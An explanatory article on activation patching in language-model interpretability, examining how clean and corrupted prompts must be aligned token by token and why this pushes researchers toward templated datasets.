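# Token-position alignment between clean and corrupted prompts in activation patching

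## Activation patching and its two prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs a language model on one prompt and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried information that the output depends on. The technique, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks implement.

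The idea behind activation patching came from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, to study gender bias. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. When "man" replaced "nurse", it chose "she" 2.4% of the time and "he" 31.5% of the time. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set a single neuron at that word to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the ratio of the two pronouns changed. Repeating this across neurons, they found that changing a tiny fraction of them could have as large an effect as changing them all.

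### Tokens and the grid of activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a set vocabulary. Common English words are usually one token each, while a rare name may be split into two or three. A token's position is its index in the prompt. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into fourteen tokens (thirteen words and a comma), with "Mary" at position 2, "John" at positions 4 and 10, and the last "to" at position 14.

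The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, picture the result as a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell holds the model's state at one position after one layer. To get from one layer to the next, the model adds two things to the state:

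new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, computes its output at each position from the state at that position alone. Attention uses the states at that position and every earlier one, so only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of reading from earlier positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

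The sentence about Mary and John is the standard test case for patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO), rather than "John", the subject (S). They call the first and second mentions of the subject S1 and S2, and the last position END. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

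In their account, it does so in three steps at different points in the grid. At S2, "duplicate token heads" attend to S1 and record that the name has occurred before. At END, "S-inhibition heads" attend to S2 and copy that information to END. "Name mover heads", also at END, then attend to the names, avoiding the repeated one, and copy the other into the prediction. Each step happens at a particular position, which is why it matters so much where a patch goes.

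### Three runs

Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is changed so that the model does not show it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupt the IOI sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". This gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John".

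1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved clean value, and let everything after it compute as usual.

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to each token in its vocabulary before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The subtraction is useful because anything in the model that merely favours names in general raises both scores and cancels out. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on clean sentences. To make results comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch produces by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

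normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Corrupted | 12.5 | 15.7 | −3.2 |
| Patched | 14.9 | 13.0 | 1.9 |

The patch moved the difference from −3.2 to 1.9, which is 5.1 out of a possible 6.8, so the normalised effect is 0.75.

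Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and position and plot the scores on a grid. For this pair of prompts, we can predict two of the scores because the prompts differ only at position 10. Copying the clean vector at position 10 before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run. Copying the clean state at position 14 after the last layer also restores the clean answer, since the model computes its prediction from that state. Between those layers, the information must move from position 10 to position 14. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 move much of it.

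Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They averaged over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. Corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. A second group of influential states were at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers.

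The meaning of a score depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a patch only destroys the model's ability to tell the two names apart, so that the logit difference is 0. With the invented numbers above, that patch scores 3.2/6.8, or 0.47. It looks half successful, but it has carried no information about Mary. The ABC prompt, the corruption that Wang and colleagues chose, mostly avoids this problem. It fills the same sentence with three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single plausible indirect object, but the grammar stays the same. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on such a prompt were −0.4 (also an invented number), a patch that brought the difference to 0 would score only 0.1.

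The two corruptions also reveal different parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the parts that deal with the difference between the prompts. Exchanging which name repeats leaves the IOI pattern intact in both prompts, so the parts that detect that a name repeats at all may look unimportant. The ABC prompt removes the repetition, so patching reveals those parts.

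### Which way to patch, and at how many positions

The three-run procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. One can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising finds activations that are necessary to keep it.

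In their example, a component C takes its input from A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either does no harm. Wang and colleagues found something like the second case in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads ("backup name movers") took over. An experimenter who only broke components in a clean run could have concluded that name movers hardly matter.

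An attention head produces an output at every token position, and a patch can replace all fourteen outputs or just one, such as the output at S2. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads on IOI, which takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair and yields one score per head. Patching each position separately would take 2,016 runs. The whole-head sweep, measured by logit difference, identified three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda took this as a sign that finding the full mechanism requires more targeted patches and considerable manual inspection.

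Patching a head at all token positions at once also doesn't show where in the sentence the head has its effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies. Three patched at all tokens, three patched at specific tokens, and one used specific tokens to find its mechanism and all tokens to evaluate it.

With either choice, the value saved at position 10 goes into position 10. This makes sense only if the two prompts match position by position, a condition called alignment.

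### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually use single patches as steps towards finding a circuit, a subgraph of the model that is thought to carry out a task. Its nodes are model components, and each edge represents the information that one component passes to a later one. Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues used a method closely related to edge patching, which they named path patching. Large models have so many edges that researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead of patching each edge, as in edge attribution patching.

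The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has 26 attention heads. Its nodes are pairs of a head and a token position, and it includes 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit, working alone, reproduces what the full model does. Researchers measure it by overwriting everything outside the circuit and examining the output. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a ratio like the normalised effect above in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The ratio is 0 for a model in which every component has been overwritten and 1 for the full model. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the word somewhat differently, for the score of an ordinary patch, computed from the logit of the clean answer alone.

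A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the overwriting procedure as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes to this procedure, such as patching edges instead of nodes, often changed the scores of published circuits a lot. They concluded, I think persuasively, that the choice of procedure partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

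### What to put in place of an activation

The value that replaces an activation is the baseline, and four are in common use.

The corrupted-prompt baseline is the one described so far: the replacement comes from the model's run on a second prompt.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts because averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is a large part of what the circuit has to detect.

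Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, with mean ablation as a check.

As their baseline, Meng and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer and ran the model from there. They then restored clean states one at a time.

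Of the four baselines, only the corrupted-prompt baseline needs a second prompt matched to the first. The zero baseline needs no other text. Neither does the noise baseline, because its corrupted run starts from the same tokens as the clean run, so the positions match automatically. The mean baseline needs a collection of prompts, but they don't have to be paired.

Most people who have compared the options advise against replacing the second prompt with noise, though doing so would be convenient. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment with both kinds of corruption and found that noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another subject did. A clear peak around layer 16 under noise was barely visible under the swap. They also report arithmetic tasks on which the swap gave the sharper result. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in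 normal use. They call their evidence for this tentative but still recommend swapping tokens, and their definition of the swap requires replacements of equal length in tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer a corrupted prompt, mainly because it gives more control. For example, patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden isolates how the model processes the person, rather than the processing that treats both as political leaders.

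Replacing an activation with its mean can also cause alignment problems. Wang and colleagues averaged each position separately. Because the word at a given position plays a different grammatical role in different sentence patterns, they averaged only over prompts built from the same pattern, and filled those patterns with names, places and objects that were each one token long. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) handles prompts of unequal length by using a separate mean for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and a single mean pooled over all later positions.

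## What it means for two prompts to be aligned

To copy an activation from one prompt into another, a researcher needs a rule that says which position in the second prompt corresponds to which position in the first. This rule is the position map. If π(i) is the corrupted-prompt position that corresponds to position i in the clean prompt, a patch at layer ℓ does the following:

corrupted state at (ℓ, π(i)) ← clean state at (ℓ, i)

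Most patching experiments use the identity map, π(i) = i, without stating it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) aligns positions by the template's section markers rather than by index, because its prompts contain time horizons and reward amounts that vary in token length.

Pairing tokens by index (the identity map) is correct only if the token at each index plays the same role in both prompts, and the patching procedure does not check this.

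### A name that is one token too long

The standard IOI sentence has fourteen tokens. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with "Annabel", and suppose, for illustration, that the tokenizer splits "Annabel" into "Anna" and "bel". The corrupted prompt then has fifteen tokens, and the identity map pairs them like this:

| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|
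| 1 | When | When | yes |
| 2 | Mary (IO) | Anna (first half of IO) | partly |
| 3 | and | bel (second half of IO) | no |
| 4 | John (S1) | and | no |
| 5 | went | John (S1) | no |
| 6 | to | went | no |
| 7 | the | to | no |
| 8 | store | the | no |
| 9 | , | store | no |
| 10 | John (S2) | , | no |
| 11 | gave | John (S2) | no |
| 12 | a | gave | no |
| 13 | drink | a | no |
| 14 | to (END) | drink | no |
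| 15 | (none) | to (END) | no partner |

Code that copies a component's output at all positions at once will usually raise an error here, because it is trying to copy fourteen vectors into fifteen positions, but code that copies one position at a time will still run.

With aligned prompts, patching position 14 after the last layer completely restores the clean answer and scores 1. Here, the same patch overwrites the state at "drink", while the model computes its prediction from position 15. The score is exactly 0 because no later layer can carry the change from position 14 to position 15.

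A patch at position 5 before the first layer replaces the first "John" in the corrupted prompt with "went", so the prompt in effect becomes "When Annabel and went went to the store, John gave a drink to". No name repeats any more, but if the output changes, the results grid will show the change as an effect of the word "went".

### Equal length, equal boundaries, equal roles

One can ask for more or less when matching two prompts. From weakest to strongest, the conditions are:

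- Equal length: the two prompts have the same number of tokens.
- Equal token boundaries: each word starts and ends at the same index in both prompts.
- Equal roles: the token at each index does the same thing in both prompts.

Two prompts with the same number of words are not necessarily aligned. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where a model handles the landmark, and with "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where it represents the language. All three prompts have four words that correspond one to one, but whether they are aligned depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits each word into.

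Equal length is the easiest condition to check. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged input, limits patching to replaced words and misspellings because its other corruptions change the number of tokens. The procedure compares the two token sequences position by position, labels the positions that differ "corrupted" and the rest "clean", and discards any pair of unequal length. Some misaligned pairs would still pass. If one misspelling adds a token and a later one removes a token, the lengths match, but the tokens between the two misspellings are shifted by one position. The comparison would then label most of that stretch "corrupted" although the text there is intact.

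Two of the fifteen sentence templates in the IOI dataset of Wang and colleagues show how badly a length check can fail. Filled with suitable names, places and objects, they give these prompts:

- Clean: "When Mary and John got a ring at the store, John decided to give it to"
- Corrupted: "After the lunch, Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a drink to"

Both have seventeen tokens. The right answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second, so a script that paired prompts by length and answer could well put them together. Around the second mention of the subject, the identity map gives:

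| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | , | store |
| 12 | John (S2) | . |
| 13 | decided | Mary (S2) |
| 14 | to | gave |

Every patch between these prompts runs without an error. Patching position 12 before the first layer puts "John" where the full stop was, so both names now occur twice. GPT-2 small handles such text poorly: when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object as well, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Patching position 13 replaces the second "Mary" with "decided", so neither name repeats and the model has little basis for preferring either. With the invented numbers used earlier, if this raises the logit difference from −3.2 to 0, the patch scores 0.47. A reader of the grid would conclude that "decided" carries about half the information needed to identify the indirect object, but the patch has only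 damaged the corrupted prompt.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, guard against this by checking boundaries. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, with few non-zero weights. The researchers copy the weights of a small group of directions from one sentence into another at the same position, then measure whether the model's choice between "is" and "are" changes accordingly. Their prompts are five-word openings with a subject, a preposition and a second noun, such as "The pilot near the doors" (my example).

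For every pair, they require the same token offset at all five word boundaries and identical tokens after the subject. They state that "Equal total length alone is insufficient". For example, if one prompt's subject were one token longer and its second noun one token shorter, the two prompts would have the same total length, but "near the" would be one position off. They also check that each answer adds exactly one token without changing how the tokenizer splits the prompt before it.

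Even when two prompts have identical token boundaries, tokens at the same position can play different roles. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", position 2 holds the indirect object, but in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it holds the subject. For a researcher studying the indirect object, these prompts are misaligned at positions 2 and 4.

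Sometimes researchers create such a mismatch on purpose. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. To separate them, they copied these heads' outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped. The name to avoid was the same but its position was wrong, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they instead used random names in unchanged positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. They concluded that the position signal matters more.

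The relevant roles in this experiment were "first name" and "second name", and under these roles the prompts match at every index. Whether two prompts match therefore depends on the list of roles, which the researcher has to choose before checking.

### Aligning a whole dataset

Patching one pair of prompts requires only pair alignment, meaning that the two prompts have the same length and each position has the same role in both. But researchers usually report an average over many pairs, and averaging the effect at position 10 requires position 10 to have the same role in every pair. This is dataset alignment, and a set of perfectly aligned pairs can lack it. For example, the factual-recall prompts that Zhang and Nanda list include some of eight, nine and eleven tokens. Each one can have a partner of its own length, but averaging over the list at position 6 could mix the last token of one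 subject with the verb of another sentence.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways earlier work met this requirement. In one, called full alignment, every example has the same number of tokens and each position has the same meaning in every example. The paper illustrates this with the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. All examples come from one template, and the nouns and years that fill it always take the same number of tokens. A score for position 8, the last two digits of the first year, can therefore be averaged directly over the dataset.

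Alignment also depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2's tokenizer splits these years into two pairs of digits. Llama 3's tokenizer puts the first three digits in one token and the last digit in another, so no token corresponds to the last two digits of the first year. Llama 3 also fails the task in this format. Haklay and colleagues measured its accuracy at 0%, against 100% for GPT-2 small. They attribute the failure to the two-digit token at the end of the prompt, which was presumably never followed by another two-digit number in Llama 3's training data.

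Under partial alignment, examples may differ in length and wording, but they share a few identified roles. The IOI dataset is the standard case. Its templates have different lengths, and Wang and colleagues identified five single-token roles that occur in all of them:

| Role | Position in the example sentence | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| IO | 2 | Name mover heads read the answer here |
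| S1 | 4 | Duplicate token heads attend to this first mention |
| S1+1 | 5 | "Previous token heads" store information about the subject's name here |
| S2 | 10 | Duplicate token heads and "induction heads" record that the name has occurred before |
| END | 14 | S-inhibition heads and name mover heads write here, and the model predicts from here |

The list includes S1+1, the token after the first mention, because induction heads, which detect that a sequence is repeating, attend from S2 to the token after the earlier occurrence. The word at S1+1 can differ between prompts while its role stays the same. It is "went" in the example sentence, but "and" if the subject comes first, as in "When John and Mary".

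Five roles were enough for a faithful circuit, but someone had to identify them by hand. "Store" has none of these roles, so the effect of a component that matters only at that token can't be averaged under any of them. Researchers often name even fewer roles. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". It names categories only for the final token of the subject and the answer options listed in the prompt, and treats every other token as its own category.

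The order of roles also matters when scoring a connection between two positions. If Mary is the IO, a head at S1 can read from IO in "When Mary and John" but not in "When John and Mary", because there IO comes later. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the IOI dataset by which name comes first and looked for a separate circuit in each half. Putting IO and S1 into a shared category would have let them keep one dataset, but it would have mixed the signals from the two names.

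### Means at each position

Mean ablation doesn't require a clean and corrupted pair, but if a researcher averages activations separately at each position, the reference prompts must be aligned with one another and with the prompt under study.

The two seventeen-token templates above show what goes wrong when prompts are not aligned. Position 12 holds a repeated name in one template and a full stop in the other, so averaging over both blends the activations at these two kinds of token. The average removes information about grammar as well as names, and either loss could cause a fall in the logit difference.

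Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging within one template at a time, but this left them with a small sample for each average. Miller and colleagues report that the original averages used around seven prompts per template, and that the circuit's faithfulness score rose steadily as they enlarged the reference set. An average over seven names probably still retains a good deal of information about those particular names, which may explain part of the rise.

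### What each intervention requires

What alignment requires depends on where the patch goes and how the researcher combines the results. In the table below, the middle column applies to a single patched run and the last column to an average over examples.

| Intervention | Needed for one run | Needed to average over examples |
|---|---|---|
| Final token only | The last token has the same role in both prompts | The last token has the same role in every example |
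| One named role, such as the last token of the subject | Both prompts contain the role, at any index | Every example contains the role |
| One component at all positions, corrupted-prompt baseline | Full pair alignment | Nothing more, since each example gives one score |
| Every position separately, plotted as a grid | Full pair alignment | Full dataset alignment |
| An edge between two positions | Both prompts contain both roles, in the same order | Every example contains both roles, in the same order |
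| Mean computed per position | Reference prompts aligned with the prompt under study | Nothing more for a single score per component |

Misalignment also affects patching one component at all positions, because activations are still copied index by index even though the result is not broken down by position. In the "Annabel" example, a head's output at "went" would overwrite its output at the first "John".

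Patching only the final token requires the least alignment between the prompts, and for some purposes it is also the most informative choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Replacing the residual stream at every position would be uninformative, because the later layers compute everything from it and would reproduce the other run.

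### Counting from the end, and moving an activation to a new index

Since the final token matters so often, many researchers count positions backwards from the end of the prompt. This is also a position map, which sends i to i + (n − m) for prompts of m and n tokens. In the "Annabel" example, it pairs every token from "and" onwards correctly. It also pairs "Mary" with "bel", which suits a researcher interested in the last token of each name. The only mismatched pair is "When" and "Anna".

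Counting from the end aligns the tokens of interest if the prompts differ in length at only one place and those tokens come after it. If two names in the corrupted prompt are each one token longer than their clean counterparts, the words between them are off by one whether you count from the start or the end. For the two seventeen-token prompts, both methods give the same wrong pairs.

When the map between positions is not the identity, patching can move an activation to a different index, and the activation may contain information about its original one. GPT-2 uses absolute position encodings, so before the first layer it adds a learned vector for each token's index to that token's vector. A state saved at position 10 and patched in at position 11 therefore still carries some information about position 10.

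There is some evidence that a shift in absolute position does little harm in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer prefixes, which moved every name to a later position but kept the two mentions of the subject (S1 and S2) the same distance apart. The average logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. They expect that most of the position signal encodes the distance between S1 and S2 rather than their absolute positions, though they had no complete account of it. The test covered only one group of heads, and other components may well depend on absolute position.

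A patched signal that encodes a distance can be wrong even when the position map pairs all the roles correctly. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject's two mentions, S1 and S2, are at positions 2 and 10, eight places apart. Replacing "Mary" with the two-token "Annabel" moves S2 to position 11, nine places after S1. A signal for "eight places back", copied from the clean S2 to the corrupted S2, would point to "and" instead of "John".

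Llama models use rotary position encodings, which add nothing to the token's vector. Each attention layer rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their indices, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. When a state is moved to a new index, all later layers apply the rotation for that index. The state still carries anything earlier layers wrote into it using the old distances, such as how far back a word stood. Attention keys saved after the rotation also keep the angle of the old index.

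## Why alignment leads to templated datasets

Two ordinary sentences almost never match token by token. Researchers who want to patch at particular positions therefore tend to write their prompts instead of collecting them, and many end up filling in the blanks of a fixed sentence. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Patching every position under the identity map requires a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same role at each index.
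2. Tokenizers split words into unequal numbers of tokens, so swapping one word for another often shifts everything after it.
3. The swapped words must therefore have the same number of tokens, and the words around them must stay the same.
4. Averaging a position's score over many pairs requires that position to have the same role in every pair, so all the pairs need one sentence frame, or a few frames with the same labelled roles.
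5. Researchers discard any pair that breaks these rules.

This is true of experiments that patch every position and plot the averages as a grid. But many experiments patch only some positions, and some of the rigidity in these datasets is unrelated to alignment.

### Words of equal length

Words differ in token count because of how tokenizers get their vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token. A word that was common in that text usually ends up as one token, while a rare word stays split into several.

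The simplest way to get words of equal token length is to allow only one-token words, as Wang and colleagues did for the names, places and objects in the fifteen IOI frames. The Greater-Than dataset goes further and uses a single frame. Haklay and colleagues describe a corrupted prompt that changes only the last two digits of the first year, so that "1741" becomes "1701". Almost any ending is later than 01, so the prompt no longer favors endings above 41. The swap replaces exactly one token only because GPT-2's tokenizer splits these years into pairs of digits.

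Zhang and Nanda used a frame of this kind to patch every attention head at every position in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The prompt defines a function, describes its arguments in order, and stops where the name of the third described argument should come. Random one-token English words fill the other slots. To corrupt the prompt, they replaced the third described argument's name in the function definition with another one-token word. On average across 200 prompts, the influential heads were mostly at that name and at the last token. Averaging by position relies on fillers with the same number of tokens.

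Even researchers who set out to relax alignment keep this habit. The method of Haklay and colleagues accepts prompts of different lengths, but for a test of gender bias they still chose 32 one-token professions to fill their sentence frames. (In this test the model has to decide whether "she" refers to, say, the doctor or the nurse.)

### Experiments that need less

An experiment that patches only the final token needs only the final tokens to match. Zhang and Nanda ran such an experiment on arithmetic, patching MLP layers at the last token of the prompt in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Each prompt contained two worked arithmetic problems and a third to complete. Alignment did not require the numbers to have the same length, but Zhang and Nanda still limited them to 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and 1 to 23 for multiplication, because the tokenizer splits large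 integers.

One likely reason for these limits is to keep each answer to a single token, because the usual metrics compare the scores of single tokens and a longer answer would need a different measure. With these limits, no sum exceeds 500 and no product exceeds 529, so the answers probably fit in one token too. The datasets would therefore probably cap the numbers even if alignment didn't matter.

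Not every experiment needs a single sentence frame. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda took prompts from two existing collections of facts and matched them into 145 pairs. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and the sentences differ from pair to pair. This works because they patched at the last token of the subject, which every factual prompt has.

Strictly, that experiment didn't need equal lengths either, because a script could have found the last subject token in each prompt and copied the activation between two different indices. But equal lengths avoid carrying absolute-position information to a new index.

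In in-context learning, a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. Each clean prompt must align with its corrupted version, but prompts from different pairs need not align with each other. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 2B lists such as Moldova–Chisinau, Georgia–Tbilisi and Tanzania–Dodoma, followed by "Germany". They corrupted each list by replacing all its words with random English words while keeping the separators.

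Each replacement had to have the same number of tokens as the original word, so the two lists match index by index. But a list that starts with "Moldova" may differ in length from one that starts with "Panama", so Bakalova and colleagues had to treat all the tokens of one word as a single position to compare lists. The lists still follow a fixed format, although their token counts vary.

### Pairs lost to filtering

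A calculation shows how quickly equal-length rules can use up data. Suppose that half the names in a pool have one token, 30% have two and 20% have three (invented shares). If a script pairs names at random, the chance that both have the same length is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If a frame has three slots and the script fills each independently, all three match with probability 0.38³, or about 5.5%. The ten-example lists of Bakalova and colleagues have 21 slots (ten inputs, ten outputs and the final query). With the same shares, about one random pair of lists in 660 million would match in every slot.

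Random pairing also changes which names remain. A name survives only if its partner has the same length, so the most common length gains:

| Tokens in the name | Share of the pool | Share after random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% |

A researcher can avoid nearly all of this loss by grouping the names by length and pairing them within each group, or by picking a suitable replacement for each word, as Bakalova and colleagues did. Both methods need enough words of every length.

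Matching token counts may be a problem when the replacement also has to be of the right kind. Bakalova and colleagues used one corruption that replaced capitals with other capitals. Their example changes "Chisinau, Tbilisi, Dodoma" to "Chisinau, Zagreb, Dodoma", leaving two of the three capitals unchanged. They don't explain this overlap, but drawing from a small group of capitals with the same token count would produce it. If many of their prompts looked like this, the corruption was weaker than its description suggests.

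Requiring equal token counts can leave few items, as a study of drug names shows. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models infer what a drug does from the ending of its name. They found that models describe the invented drug "dimicillin" as an antibiotic. For patching, they used sets of four names: the real drug, a nonsense stem with the real ending, the real stem with a nonsense ending, and a fully nonsense name. They had matched the nonsense parts to the real ones by length in letters, which doesn't guarantee equal token counts, so they kept only the sets in which all four names, and all four full prompts, had the same number of tokens.

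The study started with 653 drugs, one for each ending, and ended with 168 sets covering 56 endings. Only about 9% of the endings therefore reached the patching stage. Besides the token-length filter, the model's probability for the target answer had to be at least 0.1 higher for the real name than for the nonsense name.

Mo and colleagues don't report how many sets each filter removed, but other numbers in the paper allow a rough estimate. In their multiple-choice test of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the models they patched, 269 drugs showed a gap reliably above 0.1. If most of those drugs passed the probability filter, something else removed about four fifths of them, and token length is the only other filter they name. They may also have limited the number of sets in a way they don't mention.

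The sparse autoencoder study by Zhang and colleagues is harder to read this way. Its largest comparison has 504 eligible inputs. Each sentence pair gives two inputs, one for each direction of copying, so this makes 252 pairs. To get there, a pair had to meet three conditions besides alignment:

- The unpatched model had to pass a check on its own answers to both sentences.
- The autoencoder had to reproduce the model's activations closely enough.
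- It had to be possible to construct an alternative set of weights that met limits on reconstruction error and on the size of the patch.

All these filters together left 252 pairs, so that number doesn't show how many pairs were lost to alignment alone. Their test of gender agreement started with fewer inputs, 42 eligible ones in one comparison. When they also required three different ways of matching patch strength to succeed, 24 inputs remained, and they could not estimate a confidence interval for the difference.

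Patching studies often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which can also remove many prompts. Haklay and colleagues built each IOI dataset only from examples that the model under study got right. GPT-2 small was right on 92.5% of the sentences in which the indirect object comes first, but Llama-3-8B was right on only 71.7%. Readers can learn little about alignment from the number of surviving prompts unless the researchers report the losses at each stage.

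### One dataset per tokenizer

A dataset built around one tokenizer may not work with another, even if its prompts stay aligned. In the Greater-Than task, Llama 3's tokenizer splits every year into the same number of tokens, so Haklay and colleagues could have patched Llama-3-8B position by position. But after the two-digit token at the end of the prompt, the model continued with blank space instead of digits, so they ran the task only on GPT-2 small.

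For other datasets, changing the tokenizer breaks the alignment. Zhang and Nanda matched their 145 factual pairs under GPT-2's tokenizer. They could use the same pairs for GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because all three use that tokenizer. For a model with a different vocabulary, someone would have to count the tokens again and discard the pairs that no longer match.

Alignment depends on the tokenizer, which makes comparisons between models awkward. A researcher who wants to run one experiment on two models with different tokenizers can build a separate dataset for each, but then a difference in the results may come from the prompts. The researcher can instead keep only the prompts that pass the alignment check under both tokenizers, which leaves a smaller dataset.

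### Corruptions and models left out

Some questions are hard to study with prompts of equal length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* therefore excludes dropout and distractor corruptions from its patching, so its patching results apply only to replaced and misspelled words. A model may well use different mechanisms to fill in missing text or ignore irrelevant text.

A corruption that inserts or deletes words changes the number of tokens, so positions in the two prompts no longer match. To study negation, for example, one might compare "The door is open" with "The door is not open", but the second sentence has an extra token. The usual fix is to add a harmless word to the first sentence and compare "The door is now open" with "The door is not open". The prompts then align, but the experiment compares "not" with "now", which is slightly different from testing the effect of adding "not".

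Alignment can also influence the choice of model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a non-thinking model, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, partly so that token positions stay fixed. A model that writes out its reasoning produces different text for each prompt, so the token just before its answer may be the 300th in one run and the 900th in another, and the tokens in the two passages have no natural correspondence.

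The excluded models may behave differently from the ones that remain. Mo and colleagues tested ten models on invented drug names, including OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before it answers. It was the most conservative of the ten when they asked bare questions such as "What is dimicillin?" or attached drug endings to everyday words ("tablecillin"). Asking other models to reason first also made them less likely to accept invented drugs. For the patching, Mo and colleagues used models that answer directly. Their stated reason for studying only two models in depth is the compute required, not alignment, but the effect is similar because they looked for the mechanism in the kind of model that relies on it more.

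### The case for templates

Templates are popular partly because they let researchers change one known thing between two prompts, which leaves few possible explanations for a change in the output. Bakalova and colleagues used this control to find out what Gemma-2 2B takes from the earlier countries in a list of capitals. They patched the information that flows from the final country to the last token, using activations from lists with the countries replaced.

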